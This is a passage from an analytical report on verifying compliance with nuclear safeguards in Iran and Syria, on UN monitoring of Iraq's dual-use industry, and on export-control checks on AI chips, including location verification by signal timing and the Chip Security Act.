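| No conclusion possible | The inspectors lack the access or information to judge | Whether anything is missing | Iran since June 2025 |
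| Closed by political agreement | Governments have stopped pursuing the matter | Whatever the inspectors had not settled | Iran in December 2015 |

A country can be found in non-compliance while inspectors are also unable to rule out diversion. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) quotes two separate findings that the Board made about Iran on 12 June 2025. The Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities "constitutes non-compliance". It also found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", which concerns the limits of what the inspectors knew rather than Iran's conduct.

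In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), disputes the first finding. He argues that non-compliance requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram". He is right that the agency has not reported any diversion, but a state also breaches its agreement by failing to declare nuclear material or by withholding answers it is required to give, just as a taxpayer who refuses to file a return breaks the law whether or not any tax is due.

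### Why "unable to verify" is not proof of diversion

Before the June 2025 war, Iran stored uranium enriched up to 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. All of it may still be there, some of it may be under rubble, or someone may have driven it away. An inspector who has not been inside since would have to write "unable to verify" in each case, so a reader can't tell from that phrase which one is true.

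The refusal to admit inspectors is a separate piece of evidence, and its weight depends on how likely an honest state would be to refuse as well:

chance of diversion after a refusal = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose, with invented values, that the chance of diversion before the refusal is 20% and that a state which has diverted material would refuse inspection 95% of the time. An honest state seldom has reason to refuse in peacetime, so this example puts its chance of refusing at 20%. A refusal then raises the chance of diversion from 20% to 54%. If the country is under attack and even an honest government would refuse 80% of the time, the same refusal raises the chance of diversion only to 23%.

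A failure to verify matters even when no material is missing. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could quickly turn that uranium into a weapon. By the end of July 2025, the agency was telling Iran that this check was already overdue. The state owes assurance under its agreement, and it can fail to provide that without having diverted any uranium.

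### The closure of Iran's weapons file in 2015

For years the IAEA had questioned Iran about signs of past work on nuclear weapons, including detonators and high-explosive tests. On 14 July 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to a deal that limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a timetable for settling the IAEA's questions. Iran would give its explanations by mid-August, and the IAEA would deliver a final assessment by mid-December. To get sanctions relief, Iran had to keep to the timetable but did not have to satisfy the inspectors that its answers were complete.

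The IAEA's final assessment, in December 2015, contradicted Iran's claim that it had never worked on a bomb. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some work had continued afterwards. It judged that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. It found no credible signs that such work had continued after 2009 or that nuclear material had been diverted to it. Some of Iran's answers remained unsatisfactory. At Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected explosive tests, the agency said that Iran's extensive building work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to check.

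The Board closed its consideration of the matter on 15 December. It had not accepted Iran's account, and its own inspectors had just rejected the main part. In September 2026 Najafi complained of "selective amnesia" in the American-sponsored draft resolution against Iran because it left out this closure, but the closure shows only that governments chose to stop asking.

The negotiators of the nuclear deal with Iran had decent reasons for not requiring a confession. Iran would probably have rejected a deal that required one, and the weapons work appeared to be long over. The deal also gave inspectors much better access to Iran's enrichment programme. The United States had made a similar choice with North Korea in 1994, as had Norway with Israel in 1990.

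The drawback of closing Iran's case emerged afterwards. In 2018 Israel publicised papers it had taken from an archive in Tehran, and inspectors later found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Iran's failure to explain such places led to the non-compliance finding of June 2025. Governments that close a case this way should say in writing that new evidence will reopen it, so that the recipient can't present the closure as an acquittal.

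### Syria, 2007 to 2026

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Bashar al-Assad's government denied this, demolished what was left and covered the site. It let inspectors visit once, in 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. For years afterwards, Syria refused to let the inspectors return.

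In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, a judgement it restated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, even though it had no confession and no building to inspect. It reported Syria to the Security Council, which never acted.

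The case first progressed in 2024, while Assad was still in power, when inspectors took samples at three other places linked to the reactor project. At one of them they found many particles of processed natural uranium, some of a kind left by turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the IAEA unrestricted access. The case stayed open for another year. The particles showed that somebody had handled uranium, but not how much there had been or where it was.

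In a letter of 17 July 2026, Syria told the IAEA about a site the agency had not known of and invited it to inspect. Stricker and Sharawi write in *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* that the government had itself only just learned of the material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, led a team to Syria in August. At the new site, the inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in finished fuel rods. At Deir ez-Zor, excavation had exposed cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to an IAEA report quoted in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*.

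The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes the Syrian reactor as gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon. A full core at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so the 55 tonnes Syria had ready would have been roughly one load. Albright estimated that the core North Korea unloaded in 1994 contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium. At the same rate, Syria's fuel would have produced about 27 kilograms, or just over three bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure.

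Israel bombed Syria's reactor before it ever ran, which made the case much easier to close. Inspectors had no plutonium to find and no years of operation to reconstruct from logbooks. They could count the fuel rods, whereas inspectors in North Korea had to work out how much fuel had gone through the reactor.

On 1 September the IAEA told its member states that it had been "able to clarify and resolve" its questions about issues previously reported to the Board, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. It also said it could now establish that Syria's former government had failed to report the reactor, the plant that made the fuel and the site that stored it. The new government had supplied the missing accounts and design information, and the IAEA had put the uranium under surveillance. The Board then declared, without objection, that Syria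 was no longer in non-compliance.

"Resolved" refers to the questions the IAEA had already put to the Board, not to everything nuclear in Syria. Some laboratory results were still outstanding, as the Nordic and Baltic states noted in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IAEA Board of Governors* (2026), and the digging at Deir ez-Zor had not finished. Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reports that the IAEA still called the identification of the reactor "very likely".

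The largest gap is where the uranium came from. In *Syria*, a British statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) asked the IAEA to keep pursuing this question. The 73 tonnes are a closing stock, and without knowing how much Syria bought or mined, nobody can draw up a balance to check whether that was all of it. Tracing the uranium's origin might also identify the supplier.

The Board was probably right to close the case anyway. Closing it removed Syria from the regular agenda but left the safeguards agreement in force, and the Board asked Grossi to keep reporting anything new. Several governments also urged Syria to adopt the Additional Protocol, which would let inspectors look more widely. Syria's foreign minister has said the country will keep the uranium for civilian purposes, although Israeli officials had told Washington they would not accept this, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium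 revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria*.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found it in non-compliance, that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The inspectors asked to see it immediately and Iran agreed. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. Its inspectors have still not seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is, whether it works or whether it contains uranium, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

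The United States joined the attack on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the latter, and the agency estimated the rest. At 60%, the 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, so with further enrichment Iran would have material for about ten bombs.

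Nobody outside Iran has checked this stock for more than a year, so the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge over it. If inspectors return and find every container, they can weigh the contents and establish what is there. If they find less, they will have to work out whether the rest leaked, lies under a collapsed tunnel or was moved elsewhere. At a bombed site, they may not be able to measure precisely enough to rule out a shortfall of 42 kilograms, which is less than a tenth of the stock but would be enough for one bomb.

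Even a full count would leave a question about the gap, because Iran also had about six tonnes of uranium enriched up to 5%, which it could have enriched further at a plant the inspectors have never seen. To rule that out, they would have to trace that stock too.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more information. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction, but Iran had let them into none of the bombed ones and had sent no report on the uranium there. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

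In June 2026 the Board again demanded information and access, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks*, 2026). A week later Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding, and Grossi said that inspectors would get into the enrichment sites under it (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). The inspectors did not get in. Iran says that the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later and resumed its attacks.

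On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany, Britain and the United States called the referral a mandatory step that the Board had already put off for more than a year (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely, since Russia and China voted against the referral and can both veto a resolution (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

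Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month. On 13 November, the week before the Board met, the IAEA reported that it was still "not able to conclude" that there had been no diversion, and Grossi suggested "incremental steps" towards a return, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, responded that normal cooperation would require an end to the state of war, a diplomatic understanding and US compliance with its commitments, according to a Persian-language report on HeadTopics. So the case remains open, and the two sides have not agreed on a first step.

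### Does a country under attack have to admit inspectors?

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In September Najafi gave the full legal argument, which was that the law of treaties excuses a state from an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He said the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors because of the danger, so it could hardly blame Iran for what they had since been unable to see.

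The IAEA replied to the February letter the next day, saying that Iran's duty to cooperate "could not be made conditional upon the elimination of perceived threats". The agency was ready to discuss how to report on the damaged sites and how to enter them safely, but Iran had not taken up the offer. The four Western governments said in September that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out.

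Iran is right that nobody can inspect a tunnel during an air raid, and the attacks did cause the break in the record. But the attacks excuse only the steps they made impossible. The IAEA had asked for a written report on the damaged sites and had offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, neither of which required anyone to enter a bombed building. The war also cannot explain Iran's failure to answer questions between 2019 and June 2025. Najafi told the Board that Iran had never suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

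Iran's better argument, which it has only alluded to by citing its "essential security considerations", is that an honest report would reveal where the surviving uranium is. The IAEA has to keep such details confidential, but the United States sits on its Board, and Iran has little reason to trust that they won't leak. The agency also can't promise that nobody will bomb a site after inspectors visit, and its legal reply doesn't address this danger. Gradual steps might, if they began with places the attackers already know about, such as the Isfahan tunnels, where the IAEA has been watching vehicles come and go in commercial satellite images.

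### What separates the two cases

Syria and Iran differ in several ways at once, so two cases can't show which difference mattered most.

The obvious explanation for Syria's disclosure is its change of government, since Sharaa's ministers could expose Assad's reactor without admitting to anything they had done themselves. A new government isn't necessary for disclosure, since South Africa disclosed its bombs under the party that had built them. Nor is it sufficient. Thirteen months passed between Sharaa's promise of access and the letter about the uranium, and without that letter the inspectors might still be analysing dust samples. Iraq after the 2003 invasion differed from both cases because the occupying powers could search without an Iraqi government's consent.

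Syria had little reason to hide its surviving uranium, while Iran has a strong one. Syria's uranium was fuel for a reactor that no longer existed. It had little military use without a reactor, and showing it to inspectors settled the main question. Iran's uranium is a short step from weapons grade. It may be the most valuable thing Iran has to bargain with, and it is worth more because nobody else knows where it is.

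Past military attacks explain less of the difference than Iran suggests. Israel bombed Syria too, and after Assad's fall it also struck the entrances to a secret site that may be the one where inspectors later found the uranium. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, reports that one of Grossi's deputies acknowledged that past attacks had impeded access in Syria. The attacks did impede access, but Assad's government then buried what was left of the bombed site and kept inspectors away. The expectation of further attacks probably matters more. Syria could hope that putting the uranium under IAEA surveillance would give Israel less reason to strike again, whereas Iran has seen attacks follow both inspections and negotiations.

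Syria also had more to gain than Iran. It wanted to end its isolation and to use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and a clean record with the IAEA helps with both. The European Union had restored its cooperation agreement with Syria in May 2026, two months before the letter, so the restoration was not a direct reward for disclosure. Iran would gain much less from disclosure alone, because it would still face sanctions and have no assurance that the attacks would stop. In September 2026 its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which is roughly how the IAEA got its answers in 2015.

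## Monitoring goods that have already been delivered

The IAEA has closed its case against Syria, but inspectors must keep monitoring the 73 tonnes of uranium metal still in the country. Recipients usually keep what they imported, often because they have legitimate uses for it, so someone has to make sure that the misuse doesn't start again.

The UN ran the most thorough system of this kind in Iraq, where the Security Council gave inspectors powers that no exporter could expect to get in a sales contract. Exporting governments mostly rely on occasional visits. Such visits are rare for AI chips, which a smuggler can move in a van, and the United States is turning to a method that locates a chip by measuring how long it takes to reply over a network.

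### Watching Iraq's industry

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Inspectors could destroy weapons, but they couldn't sensibly destroy every machine that might make one, because a fermenter that produces vaccine can also produce anthrax bacteria. Resolution 715, passed in October 1991, therefore approved plans to leave such equipment in place and monitor it indefinitely.

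Iraq resisted monitoring for two years. In June 1993 it obstructed camera installation, according to the Washington Institute. It acknowledged its duties under Resolution 715 only on 26 November 1993, according to UNSCOM's report (United Nations, 1994). It submitted its first full declarations the following January. UNSCOM compared them with its own inspection results and drew up lists of sites, equipment and materials to monitor.

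Inspectors then fixed numbered tags to machines such as fermenters and chemical reactors, so that a later visitor could tell whether anyone had moved or swapped one. More than a hundred cameras sent pictures to a monitoring centre in Baghdad. Specialists based there visited sites without notice, often by helicopter. They used the tags and camera pictures to decide what to look at, and also checked areas outside the fixed cameras' view.

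Imports were harder to follow because, until 1996, each exporting government decided for itself which goods counted as dual-use. Resolution 1051, passed that March, set up a common list and required both Iraq and the selling country to notify a joint UNSCOM and IAEA office in New York of any listed item. UNSCOM's *Report to the Security Council* (1999) says the aim was timely information about each sale. If only the seller sent a notice, inspectors knew what to ask Iraq about. If neither did and inspectors later found the item, they didn't have to prove that Iraq was misusing it, because the missing notice was already a breach.

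UNMOVIC (2006), the body that replaced UNSCOM, later wrote that this system had given "a high degree of confidence" that nobody diverted dual-use imports to banned work. The inspectors were judging their own system, and their conclusion is more convincing for goods that at least one side had reported than for goods that neither side had reported.

In an April 1995 report, UNSCOM explained why inspectors had to know about Iraq's past to monitor it well (United Nations, 1995). They needed to know which machines the old weapons programmes had owned before they could be sure of watching them all. They also needed to know how Iraq had bought its equipment, so that the import checks would cover the same routes. The report recommended that monitoring inside Iraq concentrate on techniques the country had already mastered, while the import checks would concentrate on what it could not make for itself.

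### Seventeen tonnes of growth media

Laboratories grow bacteria in nutrients called growth media. Hospitals use small quantities to identify infections, while a biological weapons plant needs tonnes. Until 1995 Iraq insisted that it had done only a little defensive research on biological weapons.

Records that UNSCOM requested from companies and governments in the exporting countries showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, mostly in 1988. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, which left about 17 missing.

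Iraq replied that it had ordered too much for its hospitals by mistake, and that the missing media had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them in 1991. UNSCOM checked this account against how hospitals buy and use media. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the product expires after about five years. Much of it had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospital laboratories buy it in containers of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening.

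UNSCOM took these findings to the Security Council in April 1995. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk. The main plant was Al Hakam, a desert site that Iraq had presented as an animal feed factory and that inspectors had already visited. Iraq still denied having put either agent into weapons. It admitted doing so in August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi workers demolished Al Hakam under UNSCOM's supervision in 1996.

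The quantity delivered is only one term of a material balance, but here it was almost enough to reveal undeclared use because civilian demand was small and easy to estimate. The same method would have revealed much less about a fermenter, because its shipping papers would be the same whether it was used for civilian work or for weapons.

The records were out of Iraq's reach, but they were scattered. UNMOVIC later counted around 80 foreign bank branches that had helped pay for Iraq's weapons purchases, along with brokers and dozens of trans-shipment companies. Many of the sellers did not know what Iraq wanted the goods for, so questioning any one of them would not have revealed the pattern.

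### The end of the monitoring

In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with searches for old weapons but let the monitoring continue until 31 October. It agreed to cooperate again in November under threat of air strikes, but a month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that it was still not cooperating fully. UNSCOM's staff left Baghdad on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq did not let the staff return.

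Within weeks, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had made similar accusations for years. The reports did lasting damage to the idea that a host country could safely admit monitoring equipment.

Nobody had monitored the tagged machines for almost four years when UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002. They learned that Iraq had imported 380 rocket engines in violation of the sanctions. It had also built a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres in tests. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision in March 2003. The inspectors withdrew later that month, just before the American-led invasion.

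The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country with no government to obstruct it. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Iraq had ended its nuclear work and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the demolition of Al Hakam had largely ended the biological programme. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

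The combination of inspections, monitoring and sanctions worked much better than most governments believed at the time. It is hard to say how much monitoring contributed, because Iraq's weapons programmes did not return between 1998 and 2002, when there was no monitoring, and sanctions remained in force throughout. The rocket engines are probably the best evidence that monitoring itself helped, since Iraq imported them when no inspector could find them.

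The lack of monitoring also left the American and British governments with little fresh information from inside Iraq by 2002, and they treated gaps in the old accounts as evidence of surviving weapons. In its last weeks in the country, UNMOVIC wrote that where it could not resolve an old question, a reinforced monitoring system might provide "compensation and confidence". The Survey Group's findings suggest that reinforced monitoring would have been the better response to those gaps.

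### Routine end-use checks

No exporter can count on having the powers that the UN had in Iraq. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports, has no right to enter a building abroad. It keeps a small number of export control officers at American embassies and sends out other agents for short trips. A check usually goes like this:

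1. Analysts choose a shipment, either because the export licence requires a check or because the order looks odd, as when a new company buys more than it could plausibly use.
2. The officer gets the shipping papers and serial numbers from the exporter.
3. The officer contacts the customer and, where the country requires it, the host government. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along.
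4. At the site, the officer looks for the goods, compares serial numbers and asks what the customer does with them.
5. If the officer cannot confirm that the customer is genuine, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which makes exporting to it slower and more awkward. For a more serious concern there is the Entity List. A company on it needs a licence for American goods, and BIS usually refuses.

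A host government can defeat this system by not replying, so on 7 October 2022 BIS set a timetable. If the government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

The policy had visible effects within ten weeks. In December 2022, BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List because China had allowed the checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not. China still bought a great deal of American technology, while Russia was already under sweeping sanctions and had little more to lose. The policy can be unfair to a company that is willing to admit an inspector but whose government does not act on the request. BIS can undo the harm quickly, though, because a successful visit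 is grounds for removal.

In the early 2020s BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. Most shipments therefore never get a visit, and customers are aware of this.

### Switzerland and the grenades

In 2012 a Swiss newspaper published a photograph of a Swiss hand grenade in Syria. Switzerland had not sold grenades to Syria. Investigators found that it came from a delivery of about 225,000 grenades to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004. The Emirates had passed some of them to Jordan, and from there they reached Syria.

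Switzerland changed its rules that autumn so that it could demand the right to inspect weapons after delivery. It had already required buyers of many weapons to promise not to pass them on. Its economic affairs office began inspections in 2013 and has since carried out dozens, most of which found the weapons where they should be. The clearest failure was in Lebanon, where inspectors in 2018 could find only 9 of 40 assault rifles and submachine guns. Switzerland then stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon.

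Norway also had the right to inspect what it sold to Israel, but did not ask to do so for 26 years. Switzerland uses its inspection rights regularly, so a request for a visit is routine and does not imply an accusation. Swiss inspectors also have an easier job than most. The buyer of a rifle is allowed to use it as a weapon, so the inspector only has to establish that the buyer still has it. With dual-use goods, the inspector has to confirm that the item is in the right building and then establish what it is being used for.

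### AI chips that moved on

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them through companies in other countries. Between the start of the second Trump administration and November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

In March, Fortune (2026) reported an indictment in which prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the American company Supermicro and two other men of diverting billions of dollars' worth of the company's servers to China. Supermicro itself is not a defendant. Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech* quotes the Justice Department's allegation that the scheme included "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". Nuclear plant operators can use dummy fuel in the same way. Inspectors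 will miss dummy servers if they only count boxes, but they can probably detect them by asking for the machines to be switched on.

The Commerce Department carried out a proper end-use check on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that it began investigating in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked the chipmaker Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore's police found no offence but warned her and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police are still investigating.

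Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The 2022 timetable did not help, because the host government had cooperated and the delay was in Washington.

The delay may have mattered because Nvidia's "no sell" decision bound only Nvidia, and other companies build its chips into servers and sell those. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* cites shipping records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. An Entity List decision in the summer of 2025 would have applied to all of these suppliers.

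In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang (*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Its reporters had found serial numbers in Chinese documents, which Gigabyte matched to servers it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte would not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed was a customer. It had required written assurances against diversion and said it did not know how the servers had got to Shanghai.

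Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records of companies linked to Huang raising finance against up to $270 million of AI computing equipment, much of it listed at the same site. As with Iraq's growth media, the most useful evidence came from records kept for another purpose. A borrower has to tell the lender exactly what the collateral is and where it is, even if it would rather nobody else knew.

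### Why so few people go and look

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar (2026) calls on-site inspections effective but too slow and expensive for routine use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that this would still be too little.

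An inspector could instead direct the customer's staff around the building by video. That costs much less, but the customer could stage the tour or generate the pictures with AI. Avellar would also let accredited private auditors do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

Chips also lose their value as evidence quickly because they are easy to move. An inspector who arrives a year late can still find a reactor, but a rack of servers can be shipped elsewhere within days of passing inspection. Frequent automatic checks would suit such goods better than a careful visit every few years, provided the checks are hard to fake.

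### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

The leading proposal, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. The verifier runs a "landmark" server at a known place, which sends a message to the chip. Modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, so the chip sends back an authenticated reply. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.

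Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × (round-trip time ÷ 2)

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and preparing the reply takes time.

A cautious verifier would allow for links faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres. The table applies both speeds to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

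| Round trip | Limit in ordinary fibre | Limit for radio | Could the chip be on the Chinese mainland or Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Yes, since the south of Hainan is about 1,900 km away |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes, and Shanghai, about 3,750 km away, is now also in range |

A smuggler can make a chip seem further away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. A decoy computer in Malaysia that forwards each message to the chip in Shanghai doesn't help, because the forwarding takes time. The decoy would have to answer by itself, which would require extracting the secret key from the chip.

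A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little because the network may have been busy or the cable may take a long route. Verifiers can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. With several servers, they can narrow the chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

The verifier may also get no reply, which could mean that the chip is behind a firewall in Shanghai or in a box in the customer's storeroom. Avellar notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smuggling typically happens. The verifier can still set a deadline for each chip's first reply and send someone to look if the chip misses it. BIS can then use the automatic test to decide where to carry out its few inspections.

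### What American law requires so far

As of early December 2026, no American law requires location checks on exported chips, but one is close to passing. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, the last senator whose agreement was needed cleared the Act for inclusion in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

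The bill might not require chips to report their own position. An earlier version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted the timing method, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that kept continuous control of the chips. Audits and certificates would leave the scheme dependent on visits and paperwork, which smugglers have learned to fake.

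There is also a gap for goods already delivered. Under an August 2025 text from the US House of Representatives (2025), a chip would need the mechanism before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The rule would not cover a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner. It would formally apply if the owner sold the chip to a smuggler, but neither the owner nor the smuggler is likely to request permission.

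Nvidia and other companies had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. On 30 November 2026, with its chief executive about to face a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. When Nvidia introduced it in 2025, its use was voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that a voluntary tool would do little to stop smugglers.

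The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but the software covers only slightly more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia sells each year. According to Nvidia, only its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove their identity cryptographically with this software. The software also runs on the older Hopper chips, but there it relies more on what the customer's computer reports.

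### The right place and the wrong use

A customer in China can use a chip remotely without the chip ever leaving Malaysia. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance trained AI models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and a location check on those chips would not have detected this use.

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU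 Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia said that the rule risked "vilifying an entire region", but that he would gladly install the tracking software if it helped honest customers get approval.

The licensing rule depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers. Avellar suggests comparing a buyer's declared business with company records, which could expose a shell company but not a real business that rents to the wrong client. An inspector would need evidence of what the chips computed, which timing signals don't provide.

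Location checks are even less informative for chips that the United States has allowed into China. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for some of these chips, including Nvidia's H200, on conditions that included a ban on military use. A location check can confirm that such a chip is in China, but not whether the buyer is putting it to military use.

### China's objections to tracking

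In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a back door. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking chips and warned that they could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door.

*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University in China, examined a draft American export rule that officials withdrew in March 2026. It argued that location checks would bring even research institutions in Europe and Asia within reach of American regulators, and that visits by US officials to inspect servers and read operating logs would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. It also argued that a cloud company would have to disclose its clients and lose their trust, or refuse and lose its supply of chips.

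The sovereignty argument is weaker than it sounds, since a seller may set conditions and a buyer may decline them. But Nvidia has few real competitors, so many buyers would find it hard to refuse. The worry about data is stronger. Fleet Intelligence collects power and temperature readings as well as location, and an outsider could use these to tell when a data centre is busy. China can also point to Iraq, where American intelligence used an international monitoring system to eavesdrop on the host government.

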